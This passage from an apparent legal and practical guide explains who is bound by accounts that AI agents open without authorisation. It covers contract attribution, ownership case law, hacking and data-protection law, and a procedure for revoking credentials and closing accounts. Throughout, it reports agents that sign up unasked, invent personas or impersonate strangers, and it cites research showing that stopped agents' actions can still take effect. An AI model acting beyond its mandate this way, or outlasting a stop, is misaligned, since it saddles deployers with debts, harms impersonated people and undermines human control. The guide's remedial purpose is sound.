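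Article 8 of the Model Law, which is optional, prevents the service from relying on an automated action if the deployer could not reasonably have expected the action and the service knew, or should have known, that the deployer did not expect it. The parties can agree otherwise. According to the guide, the article is meant for outcomes that the deployer would have rejected, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms.

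Both conditions are hard for a deployer to meet. Reports of agents opening accounts are now common enough that a deployer who gives an agent open web access can hardly call a sign-up unforeseeable. The service usually sees a valid form from a working address and has no reason to be suspicious. Even the flood of accounts at RubyGems might not qualify, because the security staff who watched it thought a human attacker had planned it.

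Apparent authority is a weaker argument for the service. It binds a principal when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. A form that an agent fills in contains only the agent's statements, so it doesn't meet this test by itself. The service has a better case if the deployer gave the agent a company mailbox and card, or if an agent provider vouched for the user with an ID-JAG. Strictly, the doctrine concerns people who act for others, so a court would have to extend it to software.

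### Whether using or closing the account accepts it

A deployer that was not bound by the sign-up could still become bound by ratifying it, which means accepting an unauthorised act afterwards, either expressly or through conduct that implies consent. Under the *Restatement*, a person must know the important facts, must accept the whole transaction or none of it, and can ratify only an act that someone did, or claimed to do, on that person's behalf.

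The knowledge requirement protects a deployer that does not yet know about the account. If a second agent uses the saved key for months and no one at the deployer notices, it is hard to say that the deployer consented. The all-or-nothing requirement works against a deployer that wants to keep the data from a trial but reject the charges under the same contract.

Ratification also requires an earlier act by someone who could have had authority, and software does not fit that description. A court might apply the rule anyway, or might treat the deployer's later use as acceptance of the terms. The choice affects how much the deployer owes. Suppose a trial became a paid plan on 16 December, and the deployer learned of it on 20 December and kept using it. Ratification would make the deployer liable from the 16th, while acceptance by use might make it liable only from the 20th.

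The table gives the probable effect of common steps that a deployer takes after it learns of an account.

| What the deployer does | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Downloads more data with the key, or keeps a site running on the account | Accepts the account |
| Pays an invoice without objecting | Strong evidence of acceptance |
| Clicks through updated terms at login | Makes a contract in its own right |
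| Claims an unclaimed account | Makes a contract in its own right |
| Does nothing for months | May count as consent, especially if charges continue |
| Logs in only to record what the account contains | Weak evidence of acceptance |
| Tells the service it did not authorise the account and asks for closure | Evidence against acceptance |

Closing an account is unlikely to amount to ratification if the deployer makes its position clear. It can do this with a short message saying that an automated tool opened the account without its authorisation, and that it wants the account closed without accepting liability for charges. The deployer should send the message before starting the closure process, because some closure pages ask the user to confirm that they are the account holder or to settle the balance. Denying the contract does not always avoid payment, since the service may still claim the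 value of what the deployer knowingly used. Paying a $25 balance is usually cheaper than disputing it.

### Terms that exclude automated sign-up

Many services restrict who or what may register. In 2025, GitHub's terms of service required a human to create each account and prohibited registration by bots, but permitted a "machine account" that a person sets up and is responsible for. Instagram's terms at that time prohibited creating accounts by automated means without Instagram's permission.

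Terms that bar agents from signing up do not necessarily prevent a contract. Most are worded as promises by the user, so when an agent signs up, a contract forms and the account holder is immediately in breach of it. The service can then suspend or close the account, but the deployer generally can't avoid a bill by pointing to its own breach.

The result differs if the service makes human acceptance a condition of having any contract. Neither the Model Law nor UETA would then make the sign-up valid, because both only prevent a court from rejecting a contract on the ground that no human took part. UNCITRAL's guide gives a contractual requirement of human involvement as an example of a separate ground on which an automated action may have no effect. But a service that knows an agent opened the account and keeps charging for it would struggle to rely on the condition later.

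Age limits apply to the person behind the software. If a fifteen-year-old's agent ticks a box confirming that the user is an adult, the statement is false, and in most US states a minor can cancel the contract anyway. If a company deploys the agent, the tick refers to whichever human accepted the terms, and there may not have been one. The service could close the account over either statement. A breach of terms may also matter under computer-misuse law, which affects what the deployer may do inside the account.

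### Disputes over social media accounts

The nearest precedents are disputes between employees and employers over a profile after the employment ended. In these cases a human opened the account, so the courts had to decide between two possible owners.

In *PhoneDog, LLC v. Kravitz* (2011), an order available on Justia, the mobile phone review site PhoneDog sued a former reviewer, Noah Kravitz. He had posted as @PhoneDog_Noah, and when he left in October 2010 he renamed the account and kept its roughly 17,000 followers. PhoneDog valued each follower at $2.50 a month and claimed $340,000 for eight months. Kravitz replied that under Twitter's terms the account belonged to Twitter. The federal court in California let the claims for misappropriation of trade secrets and conversion (wrongfully taking property) go ahead, but said it could not yet decide who owned the account.

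PhoneDog's amended claims also survived a motion to dismiss in January 2012. Balasubramani (2012), in *Court Denies Kravitz's Motion to Dismiss PhoneDog's Amended Claims*, had thought the original claims "weak at best". The parties later settled, so the case did not decide who owned the account. For accounts opened by agents, it shows only that a company name in a username is enough to start a dispute over ownership.

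In Eagle v. Morgan, a case tried in Pennsylvania, Linda Eagle had shared her LinkedIn password with colleagues at Edcomm, the company she co-founded. When Edcomm dismissed her in June 2011, they locked her out and replaced most of her details with her successor's (Balasubramani 2013, *Ex-Employer's Hijacking of a LinkedIn Account Is a Publicity Rights Violation*). The judge found that the account "belonged to Eagle alone" (quoted in E-Commerce Times). Edcomm had no policy that claimed such accounts, did not require employees to have them and did not pay for them. Eagle also won on the misuse of her name, but received no money because she could not prove a loss.

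The judge relied on a LinkedIn term that individually bound anyone who used the site for a company. In comments on Balasubramani's post, the law professor Eric Goldman objected that this term makes the employee liable alongside the company but does not give the employee ownership. If an agent enters an employee's name when it opens an account, a term like this could make the employee personally responsible without giving them the right to keep the account.

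JLM Couture v. Gutman sets out the clearest test for who owns an account. Hayley Paige Gutman designed wedding dresses for JLM and opened Pinterest and Instagram accounts soon after joining the company. Both sides used the accounts to sell dresses. The trial court weighed six factors and gave JLM control of them. In January 2024 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, rejected that approach and told the trial court to identify the original owner first, then look for a valid transfer. If Gutman opened the accounts with her own details and for her own use, later business use would not change the owner.

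The trial court applied the test in its order of 8 May 2024 in *JLM Couture, Inc. v. Gutman*, also on Justia. Gutman had opened the accounts with her personal email address and phone number, and her first posts included the New York skyline and her living room. JLM could not show that she had opened them solely as its agent. Her contract gave JLM her designs, and its staff handbook added "programs, spreadsheets, databases", but the judge did not think either covered a social media account. Instagram's current terms also barred transfers.

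That order was a preliminary ruling on who was likely to win, and the parties settled six days later. According to *From Creation to Control* (2024), an article by the law firm Dechert, Gutman paid JLM $263,000 for the accounts and the associated intellectual property. The order had returned the logins to her but left JLM's rights in her trade name in place, which is probably why she paid.

Some lawyers doubt that the question is settled. Dechert's *Ownership of Social Media Accounts* (2024) called the Second Circuit's opinion the most influential so far but noted that two earlier bankruptcy rulings had conflicted. A post about the same opinion on Eric Goldman's blog was titled *Courts Still Have No Clue How to Determine Who Owns Social Media Accounts* (2024).

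The JLM test is easier to apply to software than to Gutman, because an AI agent has no personal use for the account that could compete with the deployer's. If the details on the sign-up form point to the deployer and the account was created for the deployer's task, the deployer has a strong claim to be the original owner. Because the court looks at the time the account was created, a register entry made before sign-up that states the account's purpose would be better evidence than months of later use.

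The test is less useful in a dispute with the service, because it settles which of two claimants has the better right to an account that the service is willing to keep open. If the service demands payment or refuses to recognise the deployer, the dispute will be about the contract, and the rules on attribution matter more.

### Applying the rules to each kind of account

| Name on the account | Probable holder | On fairly firm ground | Untested |
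|---|---|---|---|
| The user's, on a new account | The user, if the user ran the agent | Software can form the contract, and the user's own contact details favour the user | Whether a sign-up the user never requested binds the user |
| The user's, for a new key in an old account | Whoever held the account already | The existing terms continue to apply | Who pays for extra use that nobody requested |
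| The deployer organisation's | The organisation | The agent's act counts as the organisation's if it ordered the sign-up | Whether it still counts when the agent broke an instruction |
| The agent's own or an invented one | The deployer, if anyone | The agent itself cannot hold the account | Whether a service that never heard of the deployer can bind it, or must recognise it |
| None | Perhaps the deployer until somebody claims the account, then the claimant | The claimant's own acceptance binds the claimant | Who answers for what the account did before the claim |

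An account opened in someone's name binds that person only if they had some connection to the sign-up. The Malaysian model whose photographs appeared on MoltMatch had no AI agent, so nobody could attribute the profile to her. If a deployer's agent signs up under a stranger's name, the stranger probably doesn't become the account holder, and the deployer may owe them compensation.

The hardest common case is an account that a work agent opened in an employee's name. Under the JLM test, a company email address and a work purpose would favour the employer, while a personal Gmail address would favour the employee even if every later use was for work. Eagle's case would favour the employee if the service's terms bind individuals and the employer has no policy on such accounts.

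With a persona account, the deployer's main difficulty is proving that the account is its own. Common law has long held people to contracts they make under false names, so an invented name does not by itself free the deployer from the contract. But to take control of the account, the deployer has to convince a service that has never heard of it, and the service may treat the false name as a reason to cancel the account. The deployer's best evidence would be the stored password, a transcript of the sign-up and control of the mailbox.

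An employer can settle part of this by stating in its employment contracts that it owns the accounts, logins and API keys that an agent opens for work. JLM's clauses failed because they listed designs and databases but not accounts, and Edcomm had no clause at all. Such a clause binds the employee but not the service, so if the service bars transfers, as Instagram does, the employer needs to be named as the account holder at sign-up.

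## What authority a deployer has to close an account

Having a working login doesn't give a deployer the right to close an account. A deployer may also have that right but no longer have any way to access the account.

A deployer has four possible grounds for closing an account. It may have the account holder's right to do so under the service's terms, or permission to use the saved credentials. Data protection law may entitle a person to have the data erased. If none of these applies, the service may agree to use its own power to suspend the account.

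### The account holder's right under the terms

Most services let a customer end the contract at any time through a settings page, although someone who bought an annual plan may still owe the full year's price. Private customers often have further legal rights. In the EU and the UK, they can generally withdraw from a contract made online within 14 days without giving a reason, and since 19 June 2026 businesses that sell online to EU consumers have had to provide a withdrawal button. These rules don't cover companies, so an organisation usually has only the rights in the service's terms.

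A holder that has lost the login must first convince the service that the account is its own, usually by showing that it controls the contact address. If that fails, a support desk may ask for the customer number, the date the account was opened, or the last digits of the payment card. It may ask a company for a signed letter or proof that the company controls its web domain. In the rainfall example, J. Marsh could supply the customer number, the card details and the task's address from the account register, even if the vault were gone.

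This process works badly for persona accounts. The service may ask for an identity document in the name on the account, but none exists, and forging one would be far more serious than leaving a forgotten trial open. The deployer should admit that its agent invented the name. The service may then cancel the account for false details, which would close it as the deployer wanted.

Admitting to a false name carries some contractual risk. The data company hiQ Labs used fake profiles while collecting data from LinkedIn, and a court found that this breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with hiQ accepting a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray. But hiQ had built a business on that data, and a service would have little reason to sue over one abandoned account.

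### Saved credentials under US law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, and obtains information. A service that sues must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Closing a free trial would rarely cost a service that much, though the cost of investigating a strange login counts towards the total. Prosecutors don't have to show any loss for the basic offence.

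The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in Van Buren v. United States (2021). It ruled six to three that Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, did not break the CFAA when he used his own valid login to look up a licence plate for money, against his department's rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that a person must enter a part of the computer that is off limits to them, so misusing a part they are entitled to enter is not enough. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down.

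A deployer that logs in to its own account to close it should pass this test, because the service issued the login to the deployer's agent during the deployer's task. A false name on the account probably doesn't change that. In 2008 a jury convicted Lori Drew under the CFAA over a fake MySpace account that broke the site's terms. A judge overturned the verdict in 2009 because it would have turned a breach of contract into a crime, as Reason's *Supreme Court Places Limits on What Actions Violate Federal Hacking Law* recounts.

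This applies only to a key that the transcript shows the agent created. If the agent found the key exposed, using it would mean entering a stranger's account.

### Accounts in someone else's name

Van Buren used his own login, so his case gives little support to a deployer that uses somebody else's. In United States v. Nosal (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the conviction of a recruiter whose associates had used a current employee's password after the firm withdrew their own access. The employee had lent them the password willingly, but the court held that permission had to come from the firm.

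If an agent signed up in its user's name, it is safest for the user to log in and close the account. With the user's written consent, the deployer can probably close it instead. Sharing the password may breach the service's terms, but the Ninth Circuit has held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

When an agent opens an account in a stranger's name, neither the stranger nor the service has agreed to let the deployer in. The deployer may know the password only because its agent chose it. Logging in to delete the profile could destroy evidence that the stranger needs, even if it might be the quickest way to end the harm. The deployer should tell the stranger what happened and ask the service to remove the profile.

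### Accounts the service has blocked

The greatest risk under the CFAA comes from accessing a service again after it has refused access. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), Power's website used people's Facebook accounts, with their agreement, to send promotional messages. Facebook sent Power a letter on 1 December 2008 telling it to stop, but Power continued. According to Fenwick's *Accessing a Website After Receiving a Cease and Desist Letter*, the Ninth Circuit held that a person can violate the CFAA once permission has been "revoked explicitly".

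Power's users had consented by clicking a button marked "Yes, I do!", but their consent no longer counted after the letter. Goldman adds in *Catching Up on Ninth Circuit CFAA Jurisprudence (Internet Law Casebook Excerpt)* that neither technical workarounds nor a third party's help would have excused Power. Facebook won almost $80,000 in damages, all for the period after the letter, according to Proskauer's *CFAA Double Feature* (2016).

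A service may suspend an account but leave an old API key for it working. A deployer who used that key would be going around a block, even if only to delete what its agent had left. The deployer should write to the service instead. For example, a deployer whose agents had opened some of the accounts that RubyGems blocked could have sent the registry a list of account names and asked it to remove whatever remained.

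The effect of a letter without a technical block is less clear. In a footnote in Van Buren, the Supreme Court left open whether contracts and policies can close the gate or only technical barriers can. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* describes the same uncertainty about letters and terms of service. A deployer that receives such a letter should treat the gate as closed, since it has little to gain from testing the point.

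### Sending an agent to close the account

A deployer with hundreds of accounts may want an agent to close them. The closest ruling is in Amazon v. Perplexity, a dispute about a shopping assistant in Comet, the AI company Perplexity's web browser. Amazon (2025) told Perplexity in a letter that Perplexity's disguised agents had no permission to enter the store or customers' accounts, and sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

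The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August 2026. The customer's own browser sent every request to Amazon, while Perplexity's servers received screenshots and returned instructions on where to click. The court held that it was the customer who accessed Amazon's computers, since the assistant was "a tool, not a person". *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) notes that the court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for using such a browser.

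A deployer that sends its own agent to close an account is in the customer's position. On the court's reasoning, the deployer accesses the service, so the deployer's permission matters, and a deployer without permission can't blame the software. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general view that AI companies whose agents broke into other systems this summer probably did not violate the CFAA, partly because no human had decided to break in. That argument might excuse a sign-up nobody ordered, but it would be much weaker for a login that a person ordered to close the account.

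The ruling concerned a preliminary order, and ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation. Ropes & Gray warns that the result might differ if an agent contacted the service directly rather than through the user's device. Many deployers run agents on rented servers or on servers that belong to the agent's maker. If the servers belong to the maker, it is unsettled whether the maker also "accesses" the service.

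Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, as the court noted. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon filed an amended complaint based on contract law on 21 September. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching Amazon's terms. Customers could still use their own accounts. On a service that bars unauthorised agents, a person should close the account by hand.

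### Private messages

The Stored Communications Act, another US law, prohibits intentionally accessing a communications service without authorisation and thereby obtaining, altering or blocking access to messages stored there. It could apply when a deployer closes a dating profile, which has an inbox, or opens a mailbox to reset a password. It is less likely to apply to a weather data account, which probably holds no messages.

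The law exempts the provider of the communications service, and it exempts users for messages sent to them. A deployer should therefore be able to read reset messages sent to a task address on its own mail domain. Neither exemption covers an employee's personal mailbox, even one still logged in on a work computer. The employee has to consent to the deployer's access or find the message themselves.

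### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

The basic offence under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is making a computer do something in order to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access and has no consent from anyone who is. The maximum sentence is two years. A more serious offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends them to hinder access to data or is reckless about whether they will. Deleting someone else's account could fall under this second offence.

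Both offences require the person to know that they lack authority. A deployer that honestly believes it holds the account has a defence. A dated note of its reasons, written before anyone logs in, would help prove that belief.

Permission to access some data does not extend to similar data. The House of Lords decided this in 1999 in a case about an American Express employee who had accessed customers' accounts outside her assigned work. An employer's authority over its staff's work accounts would not cover an employee's private account on the same service, even if the same agent had opened both.

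### Data protection rights

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when the service no longer needs it or had no lawful basis for collecting it. UK law has a nearly identical right. The service normally has one month to respond and can take two more for complex requests. If it has reasonable doubts about who is asking, it can request proof of identity. A user who has lost the password to an account in their own name can often pass that check with an identity document.

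California's deletion right is for state residents and applies only to businesses above certain sizes. The business has 45 days to respond and can extend this once by another 45. The right covers only data that the business collected from the person making the request. The Malaysian model whose photographs appeared on MoltMatch did not supply them to the site, so the right would not help her even if she lived in California. The GDPR covers personal data from any source, but she could use it only if the site had a sufficient link to Europe.

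These rights belong to natural persons, meaning human beings. A company can't ask a service to erase data about itself, and an invented persona has none of these rights. Some data attached to a persona account may still concern a real person, such as the holder of the payment card. MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator might be able to request erasure on that basis, but would have to tell GitHub who they were.

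When a company uses a service to handle other people's personal data, Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract under which the service must delete or return the data, as the company chooses, when the work ends. A deployer could rely on that clause if its agent had stored customer records in a database the agent opened for work. The deployer would have to check that such a contract exists, because an agent that signs up for a free trial may not have accepted one.

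A user can authorise a deployer to send a deletion request for them. In California the representative must be a person or a business, so the AI agent can't be one. A successful request doesn't always close the account. A service may erase the user's name and messages but keep invoices that tax law requires, and any debt remains. Many services still close the account because they can't run it without a name or contact address.

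### Asking the service to suspend the account

Nearly every service reserves the right to suspend accounts that break its rules, and RubyGems used that power in May 2026 without knowing who was behind the accounts. A deployer that asks a service to act needs only to persuade it that the account breaks a rule or poses a danger, not to prove that the deployer holds the account.

The deployer's report to the service should give the account's name or address, the time of sign-up, why the deployer believes its agent opened the account, and what action it wants. Details that outsiders cannot see, such as the exact minute of sign-up, are the most persuasive, because services also receive false reports from people who want a rival's account taken down. A deployer that wants the content kept as evidence should ask for suspension and say that it does not want deletion.

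Many services accept impersonation reports only from the person impersonated or a representative, and ask for an identity document. The impersonated model would have to send one to a site she had never joined. If the deployer confirmed that its agent had created the profile, the site would have less reason to doubt her.

By reporting an account, the deployer also discloses that its software broke the service's rules. The service could respond by suspending the deployer's other accounts, so a deployer that depends on the service should find out what it would lose before reporting. Staying silent carries the same risk if the service later connects the accounts itself.

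In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to provide an easy way to report illegal content and to tell the person who reported it what they decided. On most larger platforms, that person can also appeal. An impersonating profile may be illegal, but one that only breaches the terms by using an invented name usually isn't.

If the service refuses, a deployer that is the account holder can ask a court to enforce the contract, but this is slow and rarely worth the cost. Amazon waited four months for its order against Perplexity and lost it five months later. A stranger faces a further obstacle in the United States, where section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most claims over what their users post. In Hassell v. Bird (2018), the California Supreme Court ruled that the review site Yelp did not have to obey an order to remove reviews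 that a lower court had found defamatory in a case against their author. The stranger may do better to seek an order against the deployer, which can then ask the site to remove its own agent's profile.

### The grounds compared

| Name on the account | Right under the terms | Saved credentials | Data protection rights | Service's power to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's | Belongs to the user, if the user is the holder | Safe for the user; the deployer needs the user's consent | Strong, because the user can request erasure | Useful if the user has lost the login or never wanted the account |
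| The deployer organisation's | Strong | Low risk unless the service has blocked the account | None for the organisation, though it may have a contractual right to deletion of customers' data | A fallback if the organisation has lost the login |
| The agent's own or an invented one | Weak, because the deployer is hard to identify as the holder | Probably low risk if the transcript shows the sign-up and the service has not blocked the account | None for the persona; a real person may reach data about themselves | Often the best route, since the false name may itself break the rules |
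| None | Nobody has a clear right until someone claims the account | The agent's key can usually delete what the agent made | Only for people whose data the agent put there | Seldom needed, because the account usually lapses |

The table applies only when the name on the account belongs to the user, the deployer or nobody. If it belongs to a stranger, the deployer should leave the saved credentials alone and ask the service to suspend the account.

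### Debts, evidence and other people's data

At most, closing an account stops future charges, and charges for earlier usage can still arrive weeks later. Some services refuse to close an account with an unpaid balance, so a deployer that disputes the debt should ask the service to close the account before the dispute ends.

A deployer may also have a duty to keep the account's contents. In US federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. A judge can penalise a party that loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, most harshly if it meant to deprive the other side of them. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

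After a complaint like Scott Shambaugh's, the deployer should stop the agent from posting but leave the account in place. The deployer can export the account's contents and ask the service to retain its logs. The service doesn't have to comply with a private request, so the export matters even when support staff seem cooperative.

Other people may have put things in the account too. A shared workspace can hold colleagues' files, and a project page can hold comments from volunteers. Deleting a software package that an agent published may break other programs that depend on it. The deployer should find out who uses the account and give them time to copy what they need. If the account holds the only copy of a customer's records, the deployer has to return or move them first, because data protection law also covers accidental loss.

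## Closing the accounts step by step

A deployer with every right to close an account can still lock itself out halfway, for example by deleting the mailbox that would have received the closing code. This order avoids most such accidents:

1. Stop the agent, so that it can't open or change accounts while the work goes on.
2. Save evidence, because most later steps destroy some of it.
3. Sort the accounts by the harm they could do, and start with the worst.
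4. Revoke credentials, because anyone with a working key can restart what the deployer shuts down.
5. Stop hosted jobs and billing, which can outlast the account.
6. Remove the content or hand it over while someone can still log in.
7. Close the account.
8. Get the service's confirmation, which usually goes to the account's mailbox.
9. Test that the old credentials fail.
10. Retire the mailbox last, because password resets, closing codes and final bills all arrive there.

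If a stranger is already using a key, the deployer should revoke that key first and save the evidence afterwards.

### Revoking, deactivating and deleting

Revoking a credential blocks one way into an account but doesn't change the account, its contents or its billing. Deactivating the account hides or freezes it, and the holder can usually bring it back. Deleting the account removes it permanently, though often after a waiting period, and some traces usually remain.

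Closing an account with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in effect deactivates it for 90 days, during which the user can change their mind, and then deletes it. GitHub's *Personal account reference* lists no such period.

| | GitHub | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Who can close it | The user, who must first hand over or delete any organisation they alone own | For a standalone account, only the root user, the main login with full control |
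| Way back | None listed | Reopening within 90 days, with any balance paid within 30 |
| Contents | GitHub deletes the account's projects, websites and hosted packages | AWS deletes nearly everything after 90 days |
| Billing | Ends at once | A last bill comes the next month, and long-term commitments run until they expire |
| Names | Anyone can take the username after 90 days | AWS never reuses the account number, and the email address can't be the main address of another AWS account |

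Some things remain after a GitHub or AWS account is closed. Comments that a deleted GitHub user left in other people's projects stay there, and GitHub assigns them to a placeholder user called "ghost". AWS doesn't cancel subscriptions bought through its marketplace, and its audit trails can continue until the user deletes them. The man whose agent enrolled him in Amazon services would have to check for marketplace subscriptions before closing the account.

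Social media services make it easy to deactivate an account instead of deleting it. *Available but Not Usable*, a 2026 study of teenagers' privacy settings, found that Instagram displays deactivation prominently on the way to deletion, which takes more steps. Somebody closing a dozen profiles could easily deactivate a few and record them all as deleted. TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat also verify the account before they delete it, so the deployer needs a working login and perhaps access to the mailbox or phone number. X deactivates an account first and allows up to 30 days to restore it, according to policies quoted in ConductAtlas' *GitHub Privacy Statement*.

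### Stopping the agent and saving evidence

An agent's actions may still take effect after someone presses the stop button. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks and found gaps in the stop controls of all of them. In some, an action from a cancelled run took effect after the software had reported the cancellation. The deployer should therefore also cut the agent's internet connection, and check a few minutes later for accounts that appeared after the stop.

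Stopping an agent occasionally triggers another process. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Somebody has to disable that trigger before stopping the agent. If a service must keep running, its replacement also has to be in place before the agent stops.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends isolating a faulty part of an agent's system and recording where it came from before deleting anything, because a repair can erase the evidence needed to reconstruct an incident. For an outside account, that means copying:

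- the settings pages, including the list of keys and connected apps, with the dates of creation and last use
- the activity log, which may disappear with the account
- invoices and the current plan
- the content, through the service's export function if it has one
- the agent's transcript, files and browser profile, if nobody has saved them yet

Each copy needs a date and time zone. The deployer can also record a hash of each file, a short string calculated from its contents. If someone later alters the file, its hash will no longer match the recorded one. Copies that contain credentials belong in the vault until the deployer has revoked those credentials.

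### Choosing what to revoke first

The first accounts to close are those that can spend money, publish under someone's name or reach other people's data. Lower-risk ones, such as a free key to rainfall data, can wait. But a deadline can change the order. For example, a harmless profile whose mailbox disappears tonight needs attention before a paid database whose mailbox is on the deployer's domain.

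*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. The account register can also use "suspended" for an account whose credentials no longer work but whose contents the deployer still needs.

Within each account, a person should first set a new password and change the contact address to a mailbox the deployer controls. Many services send a code to the old address before accepting a new one, so the change has to happen while the old mailbox is still accessible. Next, the person should sign out every open session and revoke refresh tokens, then access tokens. If the access tokens were revoked first, a program with a refresh token could replace them within seconds. The person should also revoke any API keys, which usually keep working after a password change.

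An incident at Ruby Central, the non-profit that runs RubyGems, shows how easily one credential can be missed. According to Ruby Central's *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event* (2025), staff removed a former maintainer's personal AWS credentials on 18 September 2025 but did not change the shared root password. They had removed his access to the vault that held it but had not considered that someone might have a copy elsewhere. Early the next morning somebody changed the root password. Ruby Central noticed only on 30 September, after the former maintainer, André Arko, reported that he still had access.

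Ruby Central calls the access unauthorised, while Arko describes his own as unintended. Ruby Central found no evidence of harm to users' data. Arko (2025) says that Ruby Central did not ask whether other shared credentials still worked, and that some did. An agent that has read a password may likewise have copied it into a script or a memory note, so the password needs to be changed even if its vault entry has been deleted.

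If another task still needs the account, the deployer should give that task its own credential before revoking the old one, and then check that nothing still uses the old one.

### Hosted jobs, bills and content

Revoking credentials does not stop work that a service has already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives a cancellation receipt, revokes the agent's token and observes the agent's process end. But a message the agent sent earlier is still in a queue, and a remote program later acts on it.

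In tests, simulated work that was already scheduled still took effect in two runs where the controller only cancelled the task, and in one where it withdrew the agent's authority but put no block at the receiving end. The work did not take effect in the two runs where the controller withdrew the agent's authority and also added that block.

The deployer therefore has to check the service's own pages for ongoing work. It should turn off schedules and webhooks (automatic messages that one service sends another when something happens) before it stops any programs that are running, because a schedule can restart a program.

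Cancelling a paid plan is often separate from closing the account, and it can take a while. *Staying at the Roach Motel* (2023), a study of subscription websites, reported that a Bloomberg customer had to go through a support chat, turn down discounts and fill in a mandatory survey to cancel. On the Financial Times site, a button marked "Confirm change" bought an annual plan instead of confirming the cancellation. A hurried person or an agent sent to cancel could press it by mistake. The deployer should start cancelling several days before a trial ends and keep the cancellation message.

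Content has to be deleted before the account is. According to the same ConductAtlas page, Reddit leaves a user's posts and comments up after the account is deleted, without linking them to the profile, so a deployer that deletes the account first can no longer log in to remove them. Before deleting an original file, somebody should open the saved copy to check that it works.

### Confirmation and testing

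AWS emails a confirmation to the root user's address within a few minutes, and treats it as a problem to look into if none has arrived after a few hours. The closure can take several hours to reach every part of AWS. If a service sends no confirmation, the deployer can save the closing page and ask support to confirm the closure in writing.

Only a test shows whether old credentials have stopped working. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) created and deleted a Google API key ten times, sending several requests a second after each deletion. The keys kept working for nearly 8 to nearly 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Google's service account keys stopped working after about five seconds, and its newer type of Gemini key after about a minute. Google first closed the report as "won't fix", then reopened it on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug.

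A single refused request during that time is weak evidence that the key has stopped working. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another, where a single test would probably have been refused even though the key still worked. Leon recommends treating deletion as a process that takes 30 minutes. A deployer can send a harmless read request every minute or so, and again after half an hour, and save the replies. It should skip the test if the service has blocked the account, for the legal reasons already given.

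The mailbox has to stay open after the other accounts are closed. AWS sends its final bill the month after an account is closed, and the account can be reopened for 90 days. AWS advises customers to keep any device they use for the second login check during that time. Keeping the mailbox for thirteen months, the same period as for the deployer's logs, should be long enough. The agent should lose access to the mailbox on the first day.

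### What the wrong order costs

Suppose an agent has signed up for a 14-day trial with a temporary mailbox and an ordinary payment card, and the deployer stops it the same day. It leaves behind an access token that lasts 60 minutes, a refresh token that lasts 30 days, and an API key with no expiry date. The mailbox vanishes after 48 hours, as the Boomlify one did. If nobody does anything else, access ends piece by piece:

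| Time after the stop | What happens | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's process ends | Everything |
| 60 minutes | The access token expires | The refresh token, which can obtain a new one |
| 48 hours | The mailbox vanishes, and with it password resets | The password if somebody saved it, the refresh token and the API key |
| Day 14 | The trial becomes a paid plan and the service charges $49 | The same |
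| Day 30 | The refresh token expires, though an access token obtained just before can last another hour | The password and the API key |
| Day 44 | The service charges another $49 | The same |
| One year | The service has made 12 charges, $588 in all | The same |

A deployer that follows the procedure on the first day pays nothing. While the mailbox still exists, the deployer uses it to change the contact address, then revokes the tokens and the key, cancels the trial and closes the account. Even if the key takes as long to revoke as Google's, it stops working within about half an hour.

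Another deployer wipes the agent's machine first, which destroys the only copy of the password. The deployer learns of the account from the $49 charge on day 14, when the mailbox has been gone for 12 days. A copy of the API key is still in a chat log and still works, but at most services an API key can't be used to cancel a plan. The deployer has to use the card details and the time of sign-up to persuade the support desk that the account belongs to it. If that takes longer than a month, it pays a second charge, for a total of $98. Blocking the card would stop the payments, but the key would still work and the deployer would still owe the debt.

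Smaller mistakes delay the closure. A deployer that revokes only the access token shortens access by an hour at most and leaves the refresh token valid for 30 days. One that deletes the mailbox but keeps the password can still log in but may be unable to close the account, because the service sends a code to the deleted address.

### Accounts that resist closing

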